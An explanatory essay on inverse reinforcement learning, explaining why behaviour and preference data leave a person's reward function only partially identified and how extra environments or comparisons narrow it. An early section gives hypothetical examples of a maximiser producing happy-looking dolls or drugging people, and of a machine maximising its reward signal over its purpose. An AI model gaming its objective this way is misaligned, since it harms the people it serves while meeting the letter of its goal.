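# Partial identifiability of reward functions and whether value learning can be finished

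## What a value learner infers, and what "finished" could mean

A value learner is a machine that infers what people want, mostly from what they do and say, and then acts on what it has inferred. AI researchers study such machines as an alternative to writing a machine's goal by hand. The best-developed mathematical version is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule that gives each step or outcome a number for how much that person wants it.

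The evidence often does not settle which reward function is right. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out that several reward functions may fit equally well however much data the learner collects. A reward function is *partially identified* when even unlimited data of a given kind would narrow it only to a set of several reward functions. The reward functions that still fit all the evidence are the *remaining candidates*. If more than one candidate always remains, it is unclear what it would mean for a value learner to finish, or whether anyone could tell that it had.

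### Why infer values and not write them down

For some tasks, a programmer can write the reward function directly. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast chess with household chores, where theory gives a programmer no guidance on which rewards would get a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A reward function for driving is even harder to write. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), imagines a programmer who must list every behaviour that matters on the road and weight each one, including how much more a pedestrian matters than a stop sign.

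A list can also leave something out, and a machine that searches hard for high scores will tend to exploit the omission. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, works through a proposal by the researcher Bill Hibbard, who had suggested training a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then building a machine to produce as much recognised happiness as possible. The cheapest way to do that is to manufacture enormous numbers of small animatronic dolls that look happy. Require real humans, and the machine drugs them. Forbid drugs, and it stimulates the pleasure centres of their brains. Each patch closes one path while the machine goes on maximising the same count. (Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.)

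Soares compares recognising valuable outcomes to recognising cats in a video. Nobody can write a rule by hand that picks out the cats, but programmers can train a system to do it from examples, and perhaps they could train one to recognise valuable outcomes too. Soares thinks some of the difficulty would remain. A training set that rates happy people high and suffering people low probably contains no animatronic dolls, because nobody thought to include them. The ratings then fit both a reward function that values people and one that values anything shaped like a person and proclaiming happiness.

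People already use this kind of inference at scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips with a 360-million-parameter model, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Developers of language models use it too. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) treats writing as a series of decisions where everything but the reward is known. There is no formula for helpfulness, so developers derive the reward from human data.

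A machine that copies people's behaviour directly also copies their mistakes, and it has little guidance in situations nobody demonstrated. Inferring the reward function behind the behaviour is harder, but a machine that has the right one can plan for itself and may do better than the person it learned from. The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", in a line that Alexander quotes.

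That line comes from Ng and Russell (2000), *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave the field its first standard methods. In the abstract, Ng and Russell describe a problem they call degeneracy, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the observed behaviour optimal. This set always includes the reward function that is zero everywhere, because all behaviour earns the same reward under it.

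The wider idea of a machine that learns what to value owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dewey. His *Learning What to Value* (2011) proposed giving an agent "a pool of possible utility functions", each of which scores whole courses of events and has a probability attached. The agent picks actions by their average score across the pool. The entry on value learning at LessWrong, an online forum, traces the proposal to Dewey's objection to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine may maximise its reward signal without achieving what the signal stood for. Russell later expressed a similar idea as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and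 colleagues, 2025) presents the probabilistic form of inverse reinforcement learning as one way to apply those principles.

### The parts of the set-up

When a man drives to work, the *state* is his situation at a given moment, including where the car is and how heavy the traffic is. An *action* is something he can do in that state, such as turning left. His *policy* describes what he would do in every state, including ones he has never met, such as a closed bridge. His reward function might give −1 for every minute on the road and a small bonus for a view of the river.

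The *discount rate*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. Adding everything up gives the return:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

The choice of γ can matter a lot. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of a language model that receives its reward at the end of a correct answer. If γ is 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens (the word-pieces that such models write in) is worth as much as one of 300, but if γ is below 1, the shorter answer is worth more.

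The learner starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to the candidate reward functions before it sees any evidence, and ends with a *posterior*, the probabilities afterwards. Bayes' theorem connects the two. Trinh, Chen and Brown (2022), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R)

where R is a reward function and D is the set of demonstrations. In words: a candidate gains probability when it made the observed behaviour more likely than its rivals did. If the driver takes the slow river road every morning, "he likes the view" gains on "he only wants to save time". Outside a few special cases nobody can calculate the posterior exactly, according to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so programs approximate it.

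To calculate P(D | R), the probability of some behaviour under a given reward function, the learner must assume a *planner*, the rule that turns a person's reward function into behaviour, with all their reasoning and mistakes. Bajgar and colleagues use the common choice, Boltzmann rationality, in which the person picks an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ). Q is the return to expect from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person picks well. At β = 0 the driver chooses at random. At β = 1, if one road is worth 2 points more than the other, he takes it about 7.4 times as often. As β grows, he gets closer to always taking the best road.

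*Regret* is how much worse an action or policy does than the best available one, judged by the true reward function. If a navigation system sends the driver on a 25-minute route when a 20-minute one was open, and only minutes matter to him, its regret is 5 minutes. If the longer route follows the river and he cares enough about that, the regret may be zero. The learner does not have access to the true reward function, so it can only compute its regret under each candidate reward function and weight the results by the posterior.

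### Three things "finished" could mean

One meaning of "finished" is *settled beliefs*, where new evidence no longer changes the learner's probabilities. The weak reading is that the probabilities have not changed recently, and the strong reading is that no further evidence of the available kind could change them. Engineers sometimes rely on something close to the weak reading. Trinh and colleagues compare their method with a baseline in which a robot declares it has seen enough once its policy stays the same over a set number of consecutive demonstrations. A teacher could satisfy that rule quickly by repeatedly demonstrating one easy stretch of road, even if the robot still had more to learn about the rest. The strong reading is more interesting because a learner that meets it has extracted everything the evidence can give.

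"Finished" could also mean reaching *a single answer*, where the evidence rules out every reward function but one. A scientist who uses inverse reinforcement learning to find out what motivates mice in a maze wants this, and Bajgar and colleagues mention that use. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change what the mouse prefers, so the doubled version needn't count as a different answer. Less trivial rewrites include potential shaping, which adds reward at some steps and takes it back at others without changing which policies are best.

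In the remaining sense, value learning is finished when only *harmless doubt* is left, meaning that several candidate reward functions survive but the doubt between them changes no decision that matters. Skalse and colleagues observe that identifying a single reward function is often unnecessary, because all the plausible ones might lead to the same outcome in a given application. Bajgar and colleagues show how this differs from the scientist's goal of learning the exact rewards. Once a learner knows that one action is worse than another in some state, it can choose correctly there and stop asking, while a scientist would have reason to continue. Doubt can therefore become harmless while the learner's beliefs are still changing.

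If a value learner reaches a single answer and that answer is right, it has also finished in the other two senses. Settled beliefs don't guarantee that it has finished in either of the others, for a standard statistical reason. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call two hypotheses *observationally equivalent* when they give every possible observation the same probability. Data cannot change the relative odds of two such hypotheses, so their posterior odds equal their prior odds.

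*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (Jiang, 2016) describes where beliefs end up when the data can only narrow a quantity to a region. Suppose people report their ages in completed years and the reports average 40. The true average lies somewhere between 40 and 41, and a million more such reports would not show where. As data accumulate, the posterior approaches the prior restricted to the region that the data allow. The probabilities gradually stop changing, as they also do when a learner converges on the truth, but between 40 and 41 they keep the shape of the prior chosen at the start.

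Florens and Simoni note, however, that data can shift beliefs about an unidentified quantity indirectly, if the prior ties it to something that can be learned from the data. For instance, a learner might start out assuming that strong habits are more often cravings. Observing a strong habit would then raise the probability it assigns to a craving, even though a wanted habit of the same strength would look identical. This shift comes from the assumed link, and it stops once the learner knows how strong the habit is.

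### The coffee drinker

An invented example illustrates this. A woman drinks coffee every morning. Either she wants it (W), or she would rather be free of it but gives in to a craving each time (C). By stipulation, both accounts predict everything she will ever do or say, including how she answers questions about coffee.

A machine that serves her can guarantee her coffee permanently, serve it when she asks, or remove it from her life permanently. The figures below show how much each action is worth to her per year. Every year is alike, so discounting would scale all the figures equally and would not change how the actions compare. The machine's prior is 0.7 for W and 0.3 for C.

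| Action | Worth if W (0.7) | Worth if C (0.3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee coffee for good | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Serve it on request | 6 | −2 | 3.6 |
| Remove it for good | −20 | 10 | −11 |

The average in the top row is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, and the others follow the same way. A machine that picks the highest average guarantees the coffee.

The machine's beliefs are settled in the strong sense before it observes any mornings. Every observation has the same probability under W as under C, so even after fifty years of watching, the machine would still assign 0.7 to W and 0.3 to C. It could learn from watching if W instead predicted coffee every day and C predicted that she skips one morning in ten. Thirty mornings of coffee in a row would then raise the probability of W from 0.7 to about 0.98.

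It has no single answer, since both candidates survive. If W is true, the best action is to guarantee the coffee. If C is true, the best action is to remove it, and guaranteeing it carries a regret of 20 a year. A machine that knew the truth would score 10 a year in either case, while the best choice without that knowledge averages 4, so the doubt lowers the score by an average of 6 a year. The choice also depends on the starting probability the designers give W, which no evidence can correct. If they had started the machine at 0.6, guaranteeing the coffee would have averaged 2 and serving it on request 2.8, so the machine would have served it on request.

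The stipulation is strong. A real coffee drinker might join a programme for quitting or laugh at the suggestion, and either response would be informative if the two accounts predicted it differently. But the stipulation is less artificial than it looks, because researchers have proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate a person's preferences from their mistakes.

Whether the doubt is harmless also depends on what the machine can do. If a technician disconnects all three options, the machine can only choose between a clean cup and a dirty one. The clean cup is better under both W and C, so the doubt doesn't affect that choice. If the technician reconnects the three options, the doubt again causes a loss of 6 a year, even though the evidence hasn't changed.

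## Listing the reward functions that fit the same behaviour

The two accounts of the coffee drinker differ on whether she acts on what she wants. Most of the mathematics starts from an easier case, in which the learner knows her planner and can work out how she would behave under any reward function. It can also observe her indefinitely in an unchanging environment. If it knows that she picks better options more often than worse ones, it can rule out the craving account and conclude that she wants the coffee, but it still cannot identify her exact reward function.

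Skalse and colleagues model the evidence as a function f, which takes a reward function and returns the data a person with that reward function would produce. If the woman's true reward function is R*, unlimited data give the learner f(R*). The remaining candidates are all the reward functions R for which f(R) = f(R*).

### Zeros and multiples

The all-zero reward function makes any behaviour optimal, but it stays on the list only if the learner assumes nothing about the woman except that she behaves optimally. A stricter learner could assume that she takes each of the tied best actions at least some of the time. Under the all-zero reward function, she would then take each available action at least some of the time, and she doesn't. Modelling her as noisily rational also excludes this function, because she would choose at random if every reward were zero.

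Multiples are harder to rule out. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, but it does change how a Boltzmann-rational person behaves if β stays fixed. At β = 1, doubling a gap of 2 points raises the odds that she picks the better option from about 7.4 to 1 to about 55 to 1. A learner that knows β could therefore infer the scale of her rewards from how consistent her choices are. But if it does not know β, it can halve β, double the rewards and predict exactly the same choices. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, deal with this in the standard way, by setting the noise level to 1 and measuring all rewards in the resulting units.

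### Potential shaping

Potential shaping produces less obvious members of the list. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, and call it the potential of that state. (A state in which everything ends must have a potential of zero.) The new reward for getting from s to s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose the woman's morning has three states, home, café and office, and ends when she reaches the office. Let γ be 0.9, and let the café have a potential of 10 and the other two states a potential of 0. A step into the café from elsewhere then gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a step out of it loses 10. Staying there gains 9 and loses 10, for a net loss of 1.

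| Step | R | Shaping term | R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | −1 | +9 | 8 |
| Home straight to office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in the café | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Café to office, coffee in hand | 3 | −10 | −7 |

Under R, she dislikes the queue at the café and likes leaving with a coffee. Under R′, she loves arriving, mildly dislikes staying, and hates leaving with a coffee. These preferences seem very different, but the trip through the café has a return of −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 under R and 8 + 0.9 × (−7) = 1.7 under R′. Going straight to the office is worth 0 under both, and staying in the café for one extra step gives a return of 1.43 under both. Her best plan under either reward function is therefore to get the coffee and leave without staying the extra step.

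The two agree because the extra rewards cancel. She gains 9 on entering the café, and by the time she leaves, one step later, the discount has shrunk the loss of 10 to a loss of 9. If she stays one step longer she loses 0.9 for staying and 8.1 for leaving, which again makes 9. Even if she never leaves, the small losses for staying add up to 9. Along any path s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the shaping terms sum to

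[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle of the path appears twice at the same discount, once with a plus and once with a minus, so the two cancel. As the path gets longer, γⁿ shrinks towards zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where she starts. On a morning that begins in the café, every possible future scores exactly 10 lower under R′ than under R, so the futures keep their order.

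Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are best. The learner can choose the potential of each state freely, so if a world has a thousand states in which the woman still has choices to make, her behaviour leaves a thousand numbers undetermined.

### What a perfect demonstrator and a noisy one fix

How much further the list extends depends on the planner. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave the list only for perfect planners and for rewards that depend on the current state alone, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Skalse and colleagues let the reward depend on the state, the action and the next state, and worked out the exact list for three planners.

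One of these planners is perfect. Someone watching a perfect chooser finds out which actions are best in each state, and nothing about how far the others fall short. If the woman always goes by the café, the direct route to the office might be worth slightly less to her or a million points less. To build a member of the list, give every state any value Ψ(s) at all. Then set the rewards so that each action she is willing to take delivers exactly that value, counting the reward now and the discounted value of the place it leads to, and each action she avoids delivers less. In symbols, R₂ fits the same optimal policy as R₁ when some Ψ satisfies

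E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γΨ(S′)] ≤ Ψ(s) for every s and a,

with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. Here E is the average over the possible next states S′. Skalse and colleagues prove that these are all the reward functions that fit, provided the person takes every action that ties for best at least sometimes. The list is very permissive. Changing the direct route's reward from 0 to −1,000 keeps the reward function on it, so the learner cannot tell a mild liking for the café from a terror of the direct route.

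A Boltzmann-rational person gives away more. How often she picks one action over another depends on the gap between them:

ln[π(a|s) / π(a′|s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s. With β = 1 and a gap of 1.7, she goes by the café about 5.5 times as often as she goes straight to the office, or on roughly 85 mornings in 100. A learner that counts 85 can work back to 1.7. If the direct route were worth −1,000, she would practically never take it. Her lapses are therefore useful evidence. This works only if her lapses really follow the assumed formula, and Skalse and colleagues themselves remark that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

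The counts give the learner gaps between actions in the same state, but no level for the state as a whole. Add 10 to every option open to her in the café and the odds between them stay where they were. This leaves one free number per state, which is the potential again. The theorem for Boltzmann-rational people is that R₁ and R₂ produce the same policy exactly when some Φ satisfies

E[R₂(s, a, S′)] = E[R₁(s, a, S′) + γΦ(S′) − Φ(s)] for every s and a.

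The same formula holds for a person who follows the *maximum causal entropy* model. She maximises her reward plus a bonus for the entropy of her choices, which measures how varied they are. Skalse and Abate defend this as a rough picture of someone with limited planning ability. Such a person may take the direct train even when a route with several changes is slightly faster, because one missed connection would ruin the faster plan.

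### Chance outcomes and places she never goes

Because these formulas average over an action's possible results, reward can also be moved between those results as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*. Say the barista gets the woman's order right 8 times in 10. She might value a right coffee at 5 and a wrong one at −5, value both at 3, or value a right coffee at 0 and a wrong one at 15, in which case she is hoping for a mistake. The average is 3 in all three cases, so she places the order equally often. Her behaviour could differ between them only if the odds changed, for example with a new barista. Results that can never happen can have any reward.

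An analyst can remove this freedom by assuming that rewards depend only on the state and the action. Much earlier work did this and, as Skalse and Abate point out, missed this part of the ambiguity as a result. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but for the coffee drinker it leaves out how she feels about getting the wrong drink.

So far the learner has known the woman's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. In practice it sees only what she does. This makes little difference if she is a noisy demonstrator, because she takes every action sooner or later and so visits every state she can reach. The only addition to the list is that rewards on steps she could never reach can take any value.

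Many more reward functions fit the behaviour of a perfect demonstrator, because she may never visit most of the places she could. Suppose she has never entered the bakery next to the café. The learner can put a reward of 1,000 on the first step she spends inside, as long as it also puts −900 on walking in from home. The visit then has a return of −900 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, which is below the 1.7 she gets from the café, so she stays away. Her behaviour fits a reward function under which the inside of the bakery is by far the best place in town. In the formula for perfect choosers, the condition on which actions are optimal therefore applies only in the states she visits, and the learner may treat any actions as optimal elsewhere. The only remaining constraint, which Skalse and colleagues note, is that the rewards on steps out of the visited states may have to offset the rewards beyond them.

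### The same limit in econometrics

Economists ran into this limit before computer scientists did. They use *dynamic discrete choice* models to estimate people's preferences from long records of their decisions. A well-known example is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines. Rawat and Rust credit Hotz and Miller (1993), Rust (1994), and Magnac and Thesmar (2002), among others, with showing that such records do not determine a unique set of preferences and beliefs.

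In a world with ten states and three actions, a reward function that depends only on state and action has thirty unknown values. Even if the learner knows the discount rate and the probability of every next state, the policy supplies only two independent numbers per state, because the three action probabilities must sum to one. That gives twenty numbers in total, so the learner is ten short, one for each state.

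Economists explain inconsistent behaviour by assuming that the woman always picks her best option but knows things the observer doesn't, such as that she has a headache or that a friend is waiting at the café. If these private influences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided, her choices have the same exponential form as in the maximum-entropy model. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models are equivalent once their scales match, meaning that the same reward function gives the same policy and the same probability for every observable history. No amount of watching would therefore show whether she skipped the café for a private reason or because she varies her choices for the sake of it. That distinction matters for deciding which of her choices were mistakes, a harder problem than the one treated here.

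Because the models coincide, theorems carry over from one field to the other. Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with showing that, for rewards that depend on state and action, choice data determine the reward essentially up to a potential. The easy half of the proof shows that adding a potential doesn't change the choice probabilities. Raising the Q of every action in state s by Φ(s) multiplies the numerator and denominator of the formula for those probabilities by exp(Φ(s)), which cancels. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the identifiability results from finite worlds to ones with infinitely many states and actions.

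The simplest member of the list is a curious one. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the logarithm of the policy itself will do as a reward function:

r(s, a) = ln π(a|s)

Suppose a woman who fits the maximum-entropy model goes to the café on 85 mornings in 100 and straight to the office on the other 15. This reward function gives −0.16 (the logarithm of 0.85) to setting out for the café and −1.90 (the logarithm of 0.15) to going straight to work. It reproduces her behaviour perfectly but contains no information beyond it. Under it, the future is worth zero from every state, because her probabilities sum to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. She therefore has nothing to plan for, and any reason she has to join the café queue comes from liking the queue itself.

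Under another reward function on the same list, she puts up with the queue to get the coffee. Kang explains that the data fit both functions because an observer can tell which actions look better to her than others in the same state, but not how much of the attraction is immediate and how much lies in what comes next. Demonstrations in one environment therefore leave a large gap in what a machine can learn about people's values, because they do not separate what a person wants for its own sake from what she does as a means to it.

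The learner can still compare policies when several reward functions fit the same behaviour. Switching from one reward function on the list to another changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the difference in value between any two policies stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this for a fixed discount rate and fixed probabilities of what follows each action.

### Picking one member of the list

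Analysts often need a single reward function to publish or to feed into another program. They get one by *normalisation*, which means adding a condition that exactly one function on the list satisfies. Econometricians usually choose an *anchor action* and fix its reward in every state, normally at zero.

Kang sets out how the rest follows. The learner first reads the gaps between actions from how often the person chooses each. It then finds the value V of every state by solving

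V(s) = γE[V(S′)] − ln π(aₛ|s)

where aₛ is the anchor action in state s and the average is over where that action leads. There is one equation and one unknown per state, so the answer is unique. Finally, the learner subtracts the discounted value of the future from the Q of each action, and what remains is its reward.

The analyst can also require the rewards in each state to average zero, or fix the value of a chosen policy from each state. Van der Laan and colleagues treat all of these conditions as cases of one rule, which fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Each condition selects a different reward function from the list. The next table applies three of the conditions to the woman's morning. In the two anchor columns, going straight from home to the office also counts as zero.

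| Step | Anchor: staying in the café | Anchor: leaving the café | Average of zero in each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to café | −1 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| Home straight to office | 0 | 0 | −0.73 |
| Stay in the café | 0 | −0.3 | −0.27 |
| Café to office, coffee in hand | 3 | 0 | 0.27 |

With staying as the anchor, the analyst would report that the woman values leaving with a coffee at 3 and minds the queue. With leaving as the anchor, the analyst would report that the coffee is worth nothing to her and that all her pleasure comes from arriving at the café. Nothing she did favours one report over the other. Neither figure is a finding about her, because each follows from the analyst's choice of anchor.

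Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction because it does not limit which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call the same assumption "far from innocuous". If the declared reward is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong too, even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly, and predictions about changed circumstances may fail. The two judgements are compatible, since a normalisation can leave the fit unharmed and still mislead anyone who reads the estimated rewards as facts about a person. The assumption is also stronger than it seems, because setting the value of a day at home to zero in every state assumes that the day is equally good whether the person is sick or healthy.

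Sometimes the analyst knows the anchor's reward. In the bus study the anchor was replacing the engine, which has a price. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction readers in which Lee, Sudhir and Wang take the payoff from giving up on the story to be zero. Van der Laan and colleagues mention that a separate dataset with observed rewards could supply the missing averages. In such cases the result can be a discovery, but it depends on a fact from outside the choice data, and we have no such fact about what a quiet morning is worth to the coffee drinker.

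Some methods choose among the reward functions using an implicit assumption. Ng and Russell originally proposed picking the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour beats the alternatives by a margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ramachandran and Amir later showed that this amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a particular prior, under which most rewards are probably zero or close to it. The method's answer therefore depends on a starting assumption, much as the coffee machine's 0.7 did.

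A more ambitious method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, tries to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. It trains a classifier to tell the person's steps from a machine's, using a score made up of a reward part and a potential part. Kang finds that, even when training succeeds completely in a world without chance, the score equals the logarithm of the person's choice probabilities, which could also be estimated by counting her choices. Separating the reward from that score requires further conditions, including that the reward depends only on where the person is and not on what she does there.

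That condition rules out some behaviour, including the coffee drinker's. At home, her next location can be the café or the office, and she prefers the café. In the café, she has the same two options and prefers the office. No reward function that depends only on her location can produce both choices. The analyst could detect this problem from her behaviour and fix it by treating "at the office with a coffee" as a separate state, but nothing she did would let an analyst detect that they had picked the wrong column of the table.

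## Narrowing the list with other evidence, and checking whether the rest matters

Watching more of the same mornings would not help a learner choose between the columns of that table. But a learner with the right model of how the woman chooses can still narrow them down by watching her in a different environment or asking her to compare courses of action. If several candidates remain, it can check whether the differences between them affect anything it has to do.

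### Watching the same person somewhere else

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of ambiguity. In *representational* ambiguity, two reward functions lead to the same best policies in every possible environment, so they differ only in how they are written down. For rewards that depend only on the state, Amin and Singh prove that this happens exactly when one is a rescaled or shifted copy of the other. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four places express the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Only *experimental* ambiguity matters, because the two reward functions would produce different behaviour in some environment where the learner hasn't watched the person.

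Their example is an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest path to a place x. It may want only x, or it may also want a place y, though somewhat less, and pass through y whenever a shortest path to x allows. The agent's behavior in the first maze fits both explanations, but the experimenter can move the walls. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent heads for y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away, which gives the learner a rough estimate of how much the agent values y relative to x.

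An experimenter who could make any action lead anywhere would need very few experiments. Amin and Singh's procedure first pairs up the places and lets the agent choose one from each pair. Each round eliminates half the places, so finding the favourite among 1,000 takes about ten rounds. The experimenter finds the least favourite the same way. The agent then chooses between each remaining place and a gamble between the favourite and the least favourite, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. For d places and an error of at most ε, the procedure takes on the order of log(d/ε) experiments.

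Amin and Singh call this degree of control unrealistic. They also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, and who picks each new maze to rule out as many remaining candidates as possible. In their simulations, one place was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried had a typical worst error of more than 5 points.

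Even when the person helps, the machine still needs a variety of environments. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine act together, and the person can actively reduce the machine's uncertainty about the reward. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) points out that this proposal considers only one environment, so the ambiguity remains.

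### When two environments are enough

Most learners have to take the environments they find. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, ask when two of them are enough. They assume that the person follows the maximum-entropy model and that rewards depend on the state and the action. In any one environment, a learner that knew the value v of every state could calculate the reward, but behaviour leaves those values free. With two environments, both calculations must give the same reward:

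ln π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(S′)] = ln π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(S′)]

Each state-action pair gives one such equation, and each state adds two unknowns. If the two environments differ in the right way, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant added everywhere. Cao and colleagues call two such environments *value-distinguishing*.

For example, in one column of the earlier table, the coffee drinker gets a reward of −1 for going by the café and 3 for leaving with a coffee. In another, she gets 1.7 for setting out for the café and nothing for the coffee. With either set of rewards, she goes by the café on 85 mornings in 100. Now suppose the café opens on a random half of mornings, she ends up at the office when it is shut, and the reward for setting out is the same whether or not it is open.

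| Account | Café always open | Café open half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out −1, coffee 3 | −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7, so 85 mornings in 100 | −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 = 0.35, so 59 in 100 |
| Setting out 1.7, coffee 0 | 1.7, so 85 in 100 | 1.7, so 85 in 100 |

If the learner counts 59, it can infer that halving her chance of reaching the café made setting out 1.35 less attractive. Reaching the café for certain must then be worth 2.7 seen from home, or 3 on arrival. The second environment therefore lets the learner separate what she gets at once from what she gets later.

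*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a version of the condition that a computer can check. The equations are written as a matrix with a column for each unknown, and the rank of this matrix is the number of independent equations. Two environments determine the reward up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states.

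The woman's morning has three states, so the rank should be 5, but is only 4. The example worked because both accounts already had a reward of zero for the direct route to the office. Without that assumption, one more number would be undetermined. Nothing in either environment leads back home, so adding 10 to the reward for everything she can do at home wouldn't change her choices.

Rolland and colleagues found that the condition often holds. It held in all 100 of the random worlds they generated, each with 18 states and 5 actions. It also held on a 100-square grid, both when they changed how often moves went astray and when they changed only the discount rate. To use the discount rate, an observer would need to watch two people who want the same things but differ in patience.

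Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including what the person does, the reward function stays ambiguous no matter how many environments we observe them in. For example, if the woman gets an extra reward of 5 on every rainy day, whatever she does, it affects none of her choices, so watching her in wetter and drier towns wouldn't reveal it.

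Even when the condition holds, the environments may be too similar to be useful. If the second café opened on 99 mornings in 100, the two accounts would predict 84.2 and 84.6 visits per 100 mornings, and it would take about a century of counting visits to tell them apart. Cao and colleagues point out more generally that when the equations are nearly redundant, small errors in estimating behaviour can become large errors in the reward.

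### What comparisons fix

The learner can also describe two courses of action to the woman and ask which she prefers. Developers of language models collect this kind of evidence by having people choose the better of two answers. The usual model of such choices resembles Boltzmann rationality. The probability that she prefers the first course is

exp(βG₁) / [exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)]

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two courses.

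How much her answers reveal depends on what she can compare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if she can compare pieces of any length from a morning, her answers determine the reward of every possible step exactly, provided the learner knows β. The proof compares a single step with no step. At β = 1, a woman who values leaving with a coffee at 3 prefers that step to nothing about 95 times in 100, compared with 50 times in 100 for a woman who values it at 0. From her answers, the learner could tell which column of the table is right and how she feels about getting the wrong drink, which it can't learn from her orders at the counter.

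These questions are strange, though, because she has to judge the step out of the café apart from anything before or after it. If she imagines drinking the coffee at her desk, her answer also reflects what happens after that step.

Comparing whole mornings is more natural but reveals less. Both columns give the trip through the café a return of 1.7 and the direct route 0, so she would answer every such question the same way under either. These comparisons can't detect potential shaping that has the same potential at every starting point, or determine the rewards of steps she could never reach. They can still distinguish the right drink from the wrong one, because she can compare a morning with the right drink to a morning with the wrong one.

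Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. If she never makes a mistake, she picks coffee over tea every time, whether coffee is worth 1 point more or 3. If she makes Boltzmann mistakes at β = 1, she picks coffee 73 times in 100 when the gap is 1 point and 95 times in 100 when it is 3, so how often she makes mistakes again reveals the size of the gap.

Noiseless comparisons only rank paths. In some environments, this determines only how the individual steps rank and which are worth zero. In others, it determines everything except the scale, because ties between longer paths reveal the ratios between the steps' rewards. For example, if taking one action once is exactly as good as taking another twice in a row, the first must be worth 1 + γ times the second. For noiseless comparisons of whole paths, Skalse and colleagues show only that at least the scale and the shaping remain undetermined.

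This advantage depends heavily on the form the noise is assumed to take. Skalse and colleagues stress that the learner must see each pair many times and that the mistakes must follow the Boltzmann formula. Suppose she instead answers one question in ten wrongly, however far apart the options are. Her mistakes then contain no information about the size of a gap, and a learner that still assumed Boltzmann noise at β = 1 would estimate every gap at about 2.2.

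Choices between gambles can reveal the relative sizes of rewards even if those choices contain no noise. If she is indifferent between a certain tea and a 70 percent chance of coffee with a 30 percent chance of nothing, the value of tea lies 70 percent of the way from nothing to coffee. Skalse and colleagues show that preferences over gambles between whole paths determine the reward function except for its scale, the shaping just described and the rewards on unreachable steps. This result uses a theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern and assumes that she judges a gamble by its average return.

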